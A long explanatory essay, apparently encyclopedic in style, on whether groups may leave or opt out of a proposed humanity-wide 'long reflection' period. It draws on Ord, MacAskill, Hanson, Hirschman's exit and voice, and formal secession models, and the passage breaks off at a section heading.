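# Rights to Leave or Opt Out of a Humanity-Wide Reflection Period

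## What is a humanity-wide reflection period, and what would it mean to leave one?

A humanity-wide reflection period is a long span in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what to aim for. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call it the long reflection. MacAskill was describing it in interviews by 2018, and Ord made it the middle stage of a plan for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). It is only a loose proposal. It responds to a worry that people may soon be able to determine the very long-run future, for instance by spreading to other stars, before they know which future would be worth having.

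### Ord's three stages

Ord calls the present age the Precipice because humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not wise enough to avoid doing so. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which either extinction or a permanent tyranny would cause.

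Ord's first stage, existential security, is reached when existential risk is low and stays low. The second stage is the long reflection. In the third, achieving our potential, humanity acts on what it has worked out. Ord compared the first stage to putting out fires and then fitting alarms and sprinklers; only afterwards would people decide how best to use what they have. He thinks some of the later work could begin now, but that securing the future cannot wait.

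In passages of *The Precipice* reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the reflection should reach "a final answer" about which kind of future is best for humanity. That answer might be a moral truth, if such truths exist, or else the view people would converge on after an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot resolve every dispute, he would settle for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives", and in a note he considers dividing the galaxies between rival worldviews.

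The case for waiting rests on how often confident people have been wrong about morality. In an interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified, because without it some people could not have good things in life. A society that settled the stars with Aristotle's ethics would have taken slavery with it. MacAskill expects later generations to find equally deep errors in today's ethics.

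Waiting also seems to take up little of the time available, on his figures. He gives the Earth another half-billion to a billion years of life, and the stars far longer. Ten thousand years is one fifty-thousandth of the lower figure, equivalent to about fourteen hours of an eighty-year life. MacAskill compares the reflection to thinking before choosing a career, and few people would call fourteen hours too long for that. But the calculation leaves out whatever might go wrong while humanity waits.

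Nobody has a firm figure for how long the period should last. Ord's guess in *The Precipice* is "centuries (or more)", though he told 80,000 Hours only that it could be as long as it needs to be. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and has also spoken of a million years. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at the research organisation Forethought, gives a much shorter estimate, since a few years with AI doing much of the thinking might bring more progress than people could make in a thousand.

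This difference in length matters to the question of leaving. A pause of a few years requires patience from people who are alive when it starts and can have a say in it. One of ten thousand years would bind three or four hundred generations, nearly all of them born too late to be asked whether they agree.

### What would stop and what would go on

In his interviews, MacAskill ruled out moving to the stars or committing civilisation to one form during the reflection period. He also opposed telling powerful AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, which he called reckless because it would close off options. The systems could supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would still make the judgements, or at most hand that role over very gradually.

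These acts are irreversible in a narrower sense than usual. An irreversible act here is one that could settle a large part of the long-run future and that nobody could undo without unbearable losses. Demolishing a cathedral doesn't qualify because, although nobody can undo it, it leaves the long-run future about as open as before.

Many things besides launching starships might count as leaving. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill lists developments that he thinks are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today and could have extremely long-lasting effects. They are institutions whose rules are enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do any task a person can), a worldwide concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to rewrite one's own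 beliefs and preferences. A reflection period would need a policy on each. Denying a dying woman a treatment for ageing until the period ends, for example, would be much harder to defend than stopping a rocket launch.

Ordinary life, including science, trade and elections, would presumably mostly carry on. MacAskill hopes humanity would deal with poverty on the way into the period, and he expects the people in it to have far better technology and understanding of the world than anyone has now. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the reflection period as an exact proposal, and it dismisses a thousand-year freeze on progress as untenable. But the economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could hold back irreversible change without a world government and a very different society.

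It is less clear who would do the reflecting. Ord reasons from what he calls the perspective of humanity, asking what everyone, including past and future people, would do if they could act as a single agent. When Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours asked whether the reflection might look more like politics in practice, he agreed that people would fight over it and that public debate today falls well short of what it would need. His standard is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who is strong at the time. He has also compared the period to the Renaissance, an age named after something that most people alive then took no part in.

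Imagining humanity as a single agent is a reasonable way to ask what would be wise, but it obscures the question of leaving, because a single agent has no members who could leave. In reality, people would have to set the limits and enforce them on others, including some who never wanted a reflection period.

### Viatopia and lock-in

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which is a halfway state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be (*Viatopia*, Forethought, 2026). He compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where people may not know where to go but can tell that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

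MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their ideals have often horrified later generations. Protopians, a name he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. MacAskill has more sympathy for protopians, but he thinks AI far beyond human ability will bring many huge problems at once. Someone will have to choose, for instance, between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom, and a rule of fixing the most urgent problem first gives little help with that choice.

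MacAskill describes what a viatopia would contain using the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. A society might have such goods too, and MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

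Two of those conditions conflict when a group wants to go its own way. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, and he wants the arrangements that secure this to be hard to overturn. A community that lives by its own values adds to the variety, but if it grows strong enough, it could overturn those arrangements. A viatopia also does not have to ban irreversible acts, and without a ban there would be no restraint to opt out of. The long reflection does include such a ban, so the problem of leaving is most acute there.

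The ban is there to prevent premature lock-in. MacAskill takes his preferred definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, and it has two parts. Some feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep more than a trivial probability.

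Forethought gives the example of a race in which the United States and China are both close to building superintelligent AI that does what its makers want, and whichever succeeds first will dominate the world. Before the race ends, futures that grow out of American dominance and futures that grow out of Chinese dominance are both possible. Afterwards, one of these sets of futures is very unlikely. This counts as lock-in because the range of likely outcomes has shrunk, even though the winner's system of government might still change beyond recognition over the following centuries.

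Ord had defined the term differently in *The Precipice*, as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it depends on who has the power to change things. If a ruler could change a regime at any moment but never will, the regime is effectively locked in.

They admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. By this definition, a successful long reflection would itself end in lock-in, since it would narrow the likely futures to the ones people had chosen. Ord and MacAskill object to narrowing only when it happens early, by accident, or because a few people chose it.

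Words like "notable" and "significantly" are open to interpretation too, and MacAskill concedes that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects of history. Anyone enforcing a ban on irreversible acts would therefore have to use judgement, and a group they ruled against might well want to leave. But leaving could itself lead to one of the clearest cases of lock-in described in *AGI and Lock-in*, in which many independent groups set out to colonise space in different directions and coordination between them becomes permanently impossible.

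### Three ways of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman named two ways of responding when an organisation, a state or an agreement goes wrong. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it from within, by complaint, argument or vote.

In the long reflection as Ord describes it, people influence the outcome almost entirely through voice, by arguing for their views. That suits people who like to argue and expect a fair hearing. Groups that keep losing the argument, or never wanted to have it, will ask about exit, as will anyone who fears that those in charge may stop listening. But a reflection period has several parts, and a group could leave one while staying in the rest. The terms below are not Ord's or MacAskill's.

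- Leaving the discussion means taking no part in the shared deliberation while still obeying its limits on irreversible acts.
- Leaving the jurisdiction means living under one's own laws and government while still obeying those limits.
- Leaving the restraint means that the limits on irreversible acts no longer bind the group at all.

A religious community of a few million people, living together in one mountain province, might believe that God told humanity its purpose long ago. They would consider ten thousand years of debate about that purpose a waste of time at best.

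The community starts by sending no delegates to the assemblies. Its schools ignore the great debates, but its members pay their taxes, answer to the national courts and launch nothing into space. Their absence leaves everyone else with less evidence, because Ord is looking for an answer on which people would converge, and agreement among only those who chose to take part is a weaker sign that he has found it. The community also loses its say. If the reflection ends in a bargain between the remaining perspectives, one with no advocate may fare badly.

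A generation later, the province governs itself, with its own courts, marriage law and police. If it has taken its territory out of the old state to form a new one, that is secession. It still respects the limits on irreversible acts, and foreign inspectors visit its laboratories and launch sites to check. Self-government of this kind is never quite complete, because an outside body keeps the power to inspect and, if necessary, to intervene. The old state has lost revenue and authority, which it may bitterly resent, but humanity's long-run future is about as open as before.

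Then the community builds ships and sends them to settle worlds where its faith will be law, and in doing so it leaves the restraint. Even people on the other side of the Earth who had always ignored the province may now be unable to choose some futures, because the settlers already occupy the worlds those futures would need.

The community could declare itself free of the limits without breaking them. For example, it could renounce the ban on settlement and then build nothing for a century. Its neighbours would still have to plan for the possibility that it would start building, so the declaration alone would change how they behaved.

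The community could also abandon the restraint without leaving the province. Forethought's essay considers the possibility of a religious zealot who chooses to be so certain that no evidence could ever change their belief. Suppose the whole community did this and designed its children to match. No argument could then change the minds of several million people and all their descendants. This is a hard case, and a ban that covered only rockets would not address it. Whether it settles a large part of the long-run future depends on how much of the world the community goes on to hold.

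The three don't have to come in the order this community took them. A newly independent province might still send its best theologians to the debates. A powerful state might keep its delegates in the assembly and vote on everyone else's limits while announcing that it no longer accepts any itself. Other countries would probably find that last combination the hardest to tolerate.

### Leavers, holdouts and individuals

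This section has so far assumed that the community once belonged to the agreement. A holdout is a group that never joined. Holdouts and groups that leave may end up acting the same way, but the complaints against them differ. A group that leaves made a promise, and it may have benefited from others' restraint while preparing to abandon its own. A holdout made no promise, so those who want to bind it must explain what gives them authority over people who never agreed, beyond the familiar claim that it is for humanity's good.

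The difference becomes less clear over a long enough period. If the province's government signed up in the first year, its citizens in the nine-thousandth year belong to a group that joined, though no living person took part in the decision. States routinely treat treaties as binding on later generations, but not usually for three hundred generations. The argument that a departing group is breaking its promise therefore gets weaker the longer the reflection lasts. It keeps nearly all its force on the few-year timetable of *For A Deep Reflection*.

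How easily an individual can leave depends on what they are leaving. One person can leave the discussion by staying at home, and most people will if the comparison with the Renaissance holds. Leaving a jurisdiction means emigrating, which takes money and a country willing to let the person in. Leaving the restraint as an individual seems far-fetched while settling another star system would take the resources of a large state, but less so if technology makes such projects cheap.

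A group that leaves, however, may take along members who did not choose to go. When the mountain province secedes, it takes residents who would have voted to stay and children who had no vote. When its ships depart, those children's children will be born somewhere they cannot easily leave. A group's right to leave may therefore deprive some members of the freedom it gives the rest, so a group's freedom to leave humanity's arrangements has to stay distinct from a person's freedom to leave the group.

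A right to leave is also different from the ability to leave, and a community might have either without the other. It might, for example, have ships but no permission to launch them. If a group has a right to leave, whoever runs the reflection period may not forbid or punish its departure, even when they are sure that the group is making a mistake. This definition does not settle which of the three kinds of leaving, if any, deserves that protection.

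## Why might a reflection period need a check from outside?

A right to leave could wreck the whole pause, so it needs a good reason. The main one is distrust of whoever would enforce the limits. In 2021, Hanson called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He thinks its supporters have badly underestimated how much power their plan would require, though he does not accuse them of wanting a dictatorship.

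### How ordinary choices become irreversible

Hanson starts with the small decisions people make in everyday life. These tend to move together because people share expectations and desires, and within a few decades their combined effect can be so broad and deep that reversing it would cost an enormous amount. Cars are a good example, though not one Hanson uses. Families bought cars one at a time, shops moved to where drivers could park, and builders put up houses far from tram lines. Any of those families could have sold its car, but a country that wanted to go back would have to rebuild its cities.

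Change of this sort happens all the time, and preventing it would be very different from preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Inspectors can watch missile silos and laboratories because their number is limited. Controlling the combined effect of where people live, what they buy and what they come to believe would require supervising nearly everyone for centuries. Hanson thinks coordination that strong should be called world government.

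Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had reached a similar conclusion by considering people's incentives. Many individuals and groups would have to give up short-term gains, and Stocker expected that only authoritarian institutions could stop them from acting in their rational self-interest. He also doubted that humanity could eliminate existential risks in the first place without making momentous, irreversible decisions. Setting up a world government for this purpose might well be one.

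Stocker moves too quickly from enforcement to authoritarianism. Democracies collect taxes and enforce fishing quotas against people who would profit by cheating. But someone who cheated on a reflection period could gain a large share of the galaxy, perhaps with one successful launch. An authority that could not allow a single failure would have reason to watch people more closely than any tax office does.

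Hanson also worries that people living through the pause would get used to a static world of debate about values, and that many would come to see it as proper, even ideal. Stocker asks why a humanity that could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Hanson adds that if ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end and the regime might go on forever. For example, if nine in ten people had to agree, just over one billion of MacAskill's ten billion could hold back everyone else.

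People could plausibly put up with this, since for most of history most people lived much as their grandparents had. This suggests that a long pause would be easier to sustain than Hanson implies, but it also makes his fear about ending it more credible.

Robin Hanson's worry about a reflection period that nobody can end comes partly from his own values. He has said he would prefer an unregulated economy of computer-emulated human minds, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*, to an eternal reflection. Many people would choose differently, but even someone who hates the idea of that economy can share his worry.

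### From ten years to forever

A veto would keep the regime going through its own rules, but rulers could also extend it deliberately, by a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines leaders of a new world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40 more. Ten terms doubling this way would total 10,230 years, slightly longer than the reflection MacAskill once imagined.

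Longer terms alone would not be enough, because each term also has to be safer for the leaders than the one before. If they had a 90 per cent chance of keeping power through each term, their chance of keeping it through all ten would be only about 35 per cent. If their risk of losing power instead started at 10 per cent and halved every term, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make each term safer than the last, through soldiers and police that always obey, leaders who never age, and citizens designed to approve of the regime.

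Hanson (2022), *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts some of this, pointing out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and yet often change their values greatly. He worries more about MacAskill's remedies. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that humanity must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself lock in humanity's values, and he criticises MacAskill for not considering this danger.

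MacAskill has since partly answered that criticism. In his Forethought essay, he remarks that all-world institutions could last longer because they lack outside competition or pressure, and he applies this to any world government, dictatorial or not. Badly run countries tend to lose trade and talented people to better-run neighbours, which a world authority would not have.

Temporary arrangements can become entrenched without anyone planning it. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill writes that shallow entrenchment can turn into deeper entrenchment, so a world that agreed only to a few minimal norms might end up with much more thorough entrenchment. He also describes a benign version, in which the country leading in AI pauses its work for a month, realises it needs more time, and extends the pause. In another of his examples, a one-month global convention adopts a constitution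 for a year and then renegotiates it.

A commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* objected that longer and longer conventions could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The commenter did distinguish the two by motive, since rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, while people who are really reflecting may change their minds about what they want. This difference is hard to see from inside, because each extension comes with a sensible-sounding reason in both cases.

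Even a well-meaning authority could fall into worse hands. In the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of a dictatorship would be about 5 per cent within five years and about 63 per cent within a century. To keep the total risk below 10 per cent over 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 95,000. No government has lasted long enough for anyone to show that it is that safe. A reflection period of a few years therefore needs an outside check much less than one of several centuries.

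### Would people think well without rivals?

Even if the authority turned out to be harmless, people might think badly if nothing forced them to think well, a problem the computer engineer Wei Dai has raised.

In a 2021 post, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wanted AI systems to handle competition so that people could deliberate in peace. Dai commented on the post, asking whether deliberation had progressed as far as it had only because of competition. According to Dai, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through European conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random, much as fashions in clothing do, since people often hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves.

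Christiano had already conceded part of this in the post, where he called competition an important sanity check and found the prospect of losing it scary. A community with bad habits of thought normally loses influence to people with more accurate views. If its share of the world's resources were guaranteed, it could keep making the same mistakes indefinitely, and everyone else could only wait for it to "snap out of it".

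But Christiano thought Dai was too pessimistic. The belief that nearly everyone will go wrong without competition is much stronger than the belief that a few groups will go wrong and competition will weed them out. Christiano saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. He allowed that Communist China might have changed course only because it was failing at basic practical problems, but he noted that threats of violence and insecure property seem essential to many of the worst cases, so a safe and prosperous world might avoid them. Dai replied that nobody can observe permanent backsliding in advance, and pointed to what looked like severe backsliding already, including personal attacks in local policy debates and friends who went on believing in a stolen election whatever arguments they heard.

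Dai and Christiano each gave a rough figure for how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation would destroy. Dai thought it could easily be more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from hard ones. He thought competition might prevent half of the easy failures and few of the hard ones, so on his numbers it would save about five of the twenty percentage points. Both were guessing in a comment thread, and neither offered a calculation. But even the lower guess puts a fifth of the future's value at risk, which is a lot for a period meant for careful deliberation.

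Dai's history is more reassuring about facts than about values, because competition is better at exposing factual mistakes, such as a farming policy that causes famine. The European empires that spread Enlightenment science also spread plantation slavery, so defeating rivals is poor evidence that a society has its morality right. An outside rival might therefore help a reflecting society correct its factual beliefs without improving its ethics.

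Christiano suggested that rival states could compete on "being a great place to live", which he thought much better than fighting wars. A neighbour that draws people away would put pressure on a complacent society without threatening to destroy it.

### Ord's bare minimum

In *The Precipice*, Ord warned that a world government, as a single point of control, could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guessed that humanity could achieve existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

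That guess is about the first stage of Ord's plan, so it does not answer Hanson, who accepts that preventing a few exceptional risks would take much less coordination. Hanson objects to the long reflection itself, where the trouble comes from involving billions of people at once. Ord's reply for that stage, in passages that MichaelA collected, is that life and progress in most areas would continue, and only bold, potentially irreversible actions would have to wait until people were confident enough about the broad shape of what they wanted.

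People might approve one project while still holding back another, since they would not need to finish the whole inquiry first. That weakens Hanson's point about the veto, because no single vote on ending the period would be needed. But the problem remains for choices that would close off many others. Ord suggests either delaying them or requiring a large supermajority, and a supermajority rule lets a minority block one proposal after another.

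Ord would mostly allow small changes that add up, and for most of them that seems right. Rebuilding cities around the car was practically irreversible, but it hardly limits what humanity could be doing in ten thousand years, so a ban on acts that are irreversible in the narrow sense that matters here would not cover it. Hanson reaches his conclusion about world government by assuming that the period would have to prevent all such changes, which Ord never asked for.

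A narrow rule can sometimes stop a change that builds up from many small acts, too. Millions of ordinary purchases, such as refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Somin cites as a success achieved without a world government, curbed the damage by restricting the chemicals involved. A fairly small number of companies made those chemicals, so governments did not have to monitor individual shoppers.

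Other changes have no such convenient place to intervene. MacAskill wants to stop any one culture from conquering the rest, and in *What We Owe the Future* he suggests international norms or laws to prevent any single country from becoming too populous. But a country's population depends on private decisions to have children or to move. An effective cap would have to interfere with both, which goes far beyond Ord's bare minimum.

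Growing dependence on AI could be just as hard to police. A hospital might let an AI system choose its treatments, and a finance ministry might let another write the budget. At first, each could take the work back. After fifty years, perhaps nobody would remember how to do it or know enough to question the results, even though no single step had been large enough to need permission.

Ord's reply therefore works when the danger comes from a few large acts, or from many small ones that depend on a few suppliers. In other cases, the people in charge would have to either accept that some of the future was being lost or ask for more power. Somin's history of federations suggests they would ask for more power. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises, despite constitutions meant to restrain them. Ord is more convincing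 than Hanson about what a reflection period would need in its first decade, but Hanson may prove more accurate if the period lasts for centuries.

### What an outside group could supply

Courts, elections and a free press could do a lot to restrain corrupt officials, and so could a clause that ended the limits unless people renewed them. But the judges and voters would have grown up in a static world. If Hanson is right that they would come to love it, they might renew the limits every time in good faith.

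People in a reflection period that included everyone would have nothing to compare it with. Suppose that after five hundred years they all agreed the debates were going well. A self-governing province with different schools and customs would give them some way to check. If its philosophers kept finding errors that the rest of the world had missed, people elsewhere would want to know why. Somin thinks the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the new democracies of Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire others in Latin America.

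Comparison can also unsettle the people next in line for power. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. He thinks such regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession, so he regards movement towards world government as the great political danger.

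Outsiders can also take in people who want to leave. Somin prefers "foot voting" to voting in elections, because a person who emigrates changes which government they live under, while a single ballot almost never changes an election. He admits that a world government might open its internal borders, but this would let people escape only a bad province, not a bad central government.

A refuge protects ideas as well as the people who hold them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. An authority able to reach every believer on Earth could do the same to any view it disliked, and the reflection might then converge on an answer only because nobody was left to disagree.

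Finally, a group could provide a check while still a member by credibly threatening to leave. Those in charge can ignore a dissenter's complaints and votes with little consequence. They would find it harder to ignore a province that might take its taxes and scientists with it, if the province could survive alone and they were unable or unwilling to hold it by force. A threat to abandon the reflection period's restraints would frighten them more than a threat to set up a separate government, but it would also give them their best excuse for sending troops.

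## How does the possibility of leaving discipline an authority?

A threat to leave works only if the people in charge would notice the loss and mind it. Albert Hirschman explained when they would in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book grew out of the case of Nigeria's state railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. Hirschman concluded that competition had made the railway worse, because the customers who cared most about late trains had switched to lorries. The managers no longer heard from them, and public money covered the losses.

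### Decline and the two responses

Hirschman assumed that every firm, club and government gets worse from time to time, often by accident, and he wanted to know what makes it recover. When people leave, which he called exit, managers see sales drop or a town's population shrink and have to work out why. People can also explain what is wrong by complaining, which he called voice, but this takes effort and usually requires others to join in.

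Exit can also happen too fast. If every customer left a bakery after one bad loaf, it would close before the baker discovered that the flour was damp. Hirschman thought a firm needs some alert customers, whose departure signals a problem, and some inert ones, whose money keeps it going while it fixes the problem.

The alert customers are often also the best critics. Parents who would campaign for better teaching may be the first to pay for a private school, and officials may welcome having fewer complaints. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to give parents vouchers so that they could express their views by moving their children. Hirschman objected that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

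Loyalty slows this loss. Loyal members stay longer than their immediate interests would suggest, which gives them time to complain and a reason to look for remedies. Their complaints carry the most weight when they might still leave, so loyalty makes complaining more effective by delaying exit without ruling it out. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman could use loyalty to explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that leaving and complaining are separate decisions, since people can complain as they leave or stay and say nothing.

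In a reflection period, the most useful critics would probably be people who believed in the project but thought its leaders were running it badly. If leaving were easy, they might be the first to go. The leaders would then be left debating with people who were content or had given up.

### Bands, merchants and emigrants

In some societies, people have settled almost every dispute by leaving. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) collects anthropologists' accounts of these societies. Among the Nambikwara of central Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much or failed to find food in hard times, and joined a band they thought better run. The Mbuti of the Central African rain forest moved camp every month, which gave people who had quarrelled a regular chance to separate.

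A single band might change beyond recognition within months, but the overall pattern was very stable. Hirschman thought regular exit had stopped large states from forming and had given people little reason to develop politics. These societies eventually could not withstand centralised states that did not let their subjects leave. Abundant empty land did not guarantee freedom, either. Hirschman found it plausible that it had encouraged slavery where lords already had power over labourers.

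Hirschman thought a state could not survive if its citizens could leave while giving up almost nothing and did so whenever they were dissatisfied. An authority that anyone could leave without giving up anything might therefore never become strong enough to prevent irreversible acts.

It is easier to move money out of a country than to move people. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, because it let traders send their wealth abroad without a trace, so princes could no longer seize it and had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith similarly argued that owners of movable capital, unlike landowners, can take their property out of a country if its government taxes too harshly or pries too much.

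Hirschman was less enthusiastic about modern capital flight. Rich people often move their capital abroad when a government tries to curb their privileges or share out the gains from growth, so the threat of leaving can block reform as well as restrain tyranny. He thought capital flight mattered less in the largest countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to influence opinion and policy instead and are more likely to make concessions. A world authority would be the extreme case, because there would be nowhere outside it to move capital.

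Governments have responded to emigration in very different ways. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 per thousand Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 Ireland adopted an economic plan intended to keep people at home. Departures fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether this was because of the plan or Britain's weaker economy. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop it.

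Hirschman wondered why more countries had not lost people to emigration on the scale of Ireland and East Germany. Part of his answer was that countries offer things people value besides income, such as peace, equality or national prestige. People also enjoy knowing their way around a society whose oddities baffle outsiders, as he had noticed while living in Colombia. A world authority would struggle to inspire that kind of attachment, since nobody would be an outsider.

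### How much can a majority take?

James Buchanan, an economist who studied how to restrain governments, was interested in groups that leave a state while staying where they live. In a 1978 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), he asked whether a threat of secession could "itself force some devolution of central government power". He and Roger Faith addressed the question in a 1987 model in which a ruling group taxes everyone else and the possibility of secession limits how much it can take.

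Imagine a country of a hundred people who each earn 100. They need a public good, say a defence force, that costs 600 however many people it protects. If they share the cost equally, each pays 6. But seventy of them form a majority and decide to make the other thirty pay more.

If the thirty seceded, they would need their own defence force, which would cost them 20 each and leave each with 80. They will therefore accept a tax of up to 20 but do better by seceding if it is higher. At a tax of 20, they pay 600 between them, which is the whole cost of the defence force. The majority then gets its protection free but cannot take anything more.

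Now suppose that leaving would cost each of the thirty another 30 in abandoned property, legal fights or worse. Seceding would leave them with 50 each, so the majority can tax them up to 50. It collects 1,500, of which 900 is pure profit. The general rule is:

*highest tax per person = cost of the public good ÷ number of people leaving + cost of leaving per person*

Small groups are in a weak position even when leaving is free. Their own defence would cost 600, so ten people would have to pay 60 each, and five could not afford it because they earn only 500 between them.

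Under the formula, rulers also have a reason to make leaving costly. If secession would cost each of the thirty 1 more, the majority can collect another 30. A constitutional right to secede could lower the cost of leaving. Buchanan (1996) later made exit, whether internal or external, central to his account of how competition within a federation limits political control over individuals.

Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit'*, found that the 1987 model wrongly ignored how secession affects markets and therefore private incomes. In the example, if losing trade cut each seceder's income from 100 to 90, the majority could tax them up to 30 even if leaving had no other cost. But the majority would probably lose trade too, which would give it a reason to be careful. Close economic ties can make a group less willing to leave and its departure more expensive for everyone else.

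Trent MacDonald and Jason Potts modelled people who can switch governments without moving. In the abstract reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Cryptosecession as Non-Territorial Exit from State-Based Taxation*, they find that exploitation falls, and eventually disappears, as switching becomes easier. If the thirty could join a government that already protected thousands of others, they would no longer have to pay 20 each to start their own.

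This arithmetic is awkward to apply to a reflection period, because the main public good is that nobody does anything irreversible. A group on Earth that abandoned the restraint would still benefit from everyone else's. The thirty would then compare their tax with paying nothing, so they would gain by leaving even if the majority asked only for their fair share of 6. The threat of leaving would therefore constrain a fair authority as much as a greedy one.

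### When does a complaint count?

Buchanan and Faith's majority knows exactly when people will leave and stops just short of it. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder wanted to explain when people would complain first, and when a government would listen. Their 2017 model is a game with four steps:

1. The government takes something from a citizen, for example by raising a tax.
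2. The citizen leaves, complains or puts up with it.
3. If the citizen complains, the government either gives back what it took or refuses.
4. If it refuses, the citizen either leaves or stays.

The citizen can also be a whole province. Suppose the authority running a reflection period takes over a province's observatory, which is worth 10 to whoever controls it. Keeping the province as a member is worth 25 to the authority. Complaining reduces the province's payoff by 1, and leaving would make it 4 better off than staying without the observatory.

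Working backward solves the game. If the authority refuses the complaint, the province will leave, because 4 is better than nothing. The authority would then have the observatory, worth 10, but not the province, worth 25, so it returns the observatory to keep the province. The province expects this and complains, because it loses 1 by complaining but ends up 9 better off once it regains the observatory, while leaving would bring only 4.

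If the province were worth only 6 to the authority, the authority would keep the observatory and let the province go. The province would leave straight away, since complaining would achieve nothing. And if leaving made the province 4 worse off, the authority would know that any threat to leave was a bluff. It would keep both the observatory and the province, worth 35 together, and the province would stay and say nothing.

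Voice therefore works in this model only when the citizen could credibly leave and the government depends on the citizen enough to prefer giving way. If both are true, a government that thinks ahead will not take the observatory in the first place. Clark and his co-authors cite Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad. The Wallenbergs hardly had to complain, so from outside their silence could look much like that of a worker with no power.

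In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats voice as the ability to take part in setting policy. Voice takes resources, but it gives members a share of the gains from avoiding a departure. Suppose a split would leave an authority and a province worse off by a combined 40. If the authority set policy alone, it could offer the province barely enough to stay and keep nearly all of the 40. If the province had a say in policy, it could claim part of that amount.

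Some political scientists think their discipline now overrates exit, and they single out these models. Both models assume that people have already organised themselves, which is usually the hardest part of politics. Clark and his co-authors also assume that the government knows everything it needs to know, but a ruler may have no idea how angry people will be if he raises the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so people who cannot leave for a cheaper supplier have every reason to protest together. They succeed because a sensible ruler raises the price in stages and backs down at the first signs of trouble.

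On this view, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. When it is moderately hard, the people with the most options leave, and the others stay quiet because they find both leaving and protesting too hard. In 2011, the political theorist Mark Warren proposed making it possible for everyone to leave, for example through school vouchers. His critics reply that most towns would end up with a few schools, enough to weaken parents' campaigns but too few for real competition.

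A reflection period that only its richest provinces could afford to leave might have the same problem. The critics have not shown that the dip in the middle exists, and they call for experiments to look for it. Their argument also assumes that rulers need some cooperation from the people they rule, or at least fear a revolt, so it offers little reassurance to people who cannot leave an authority that needs nothing from them.

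### What happened where people left

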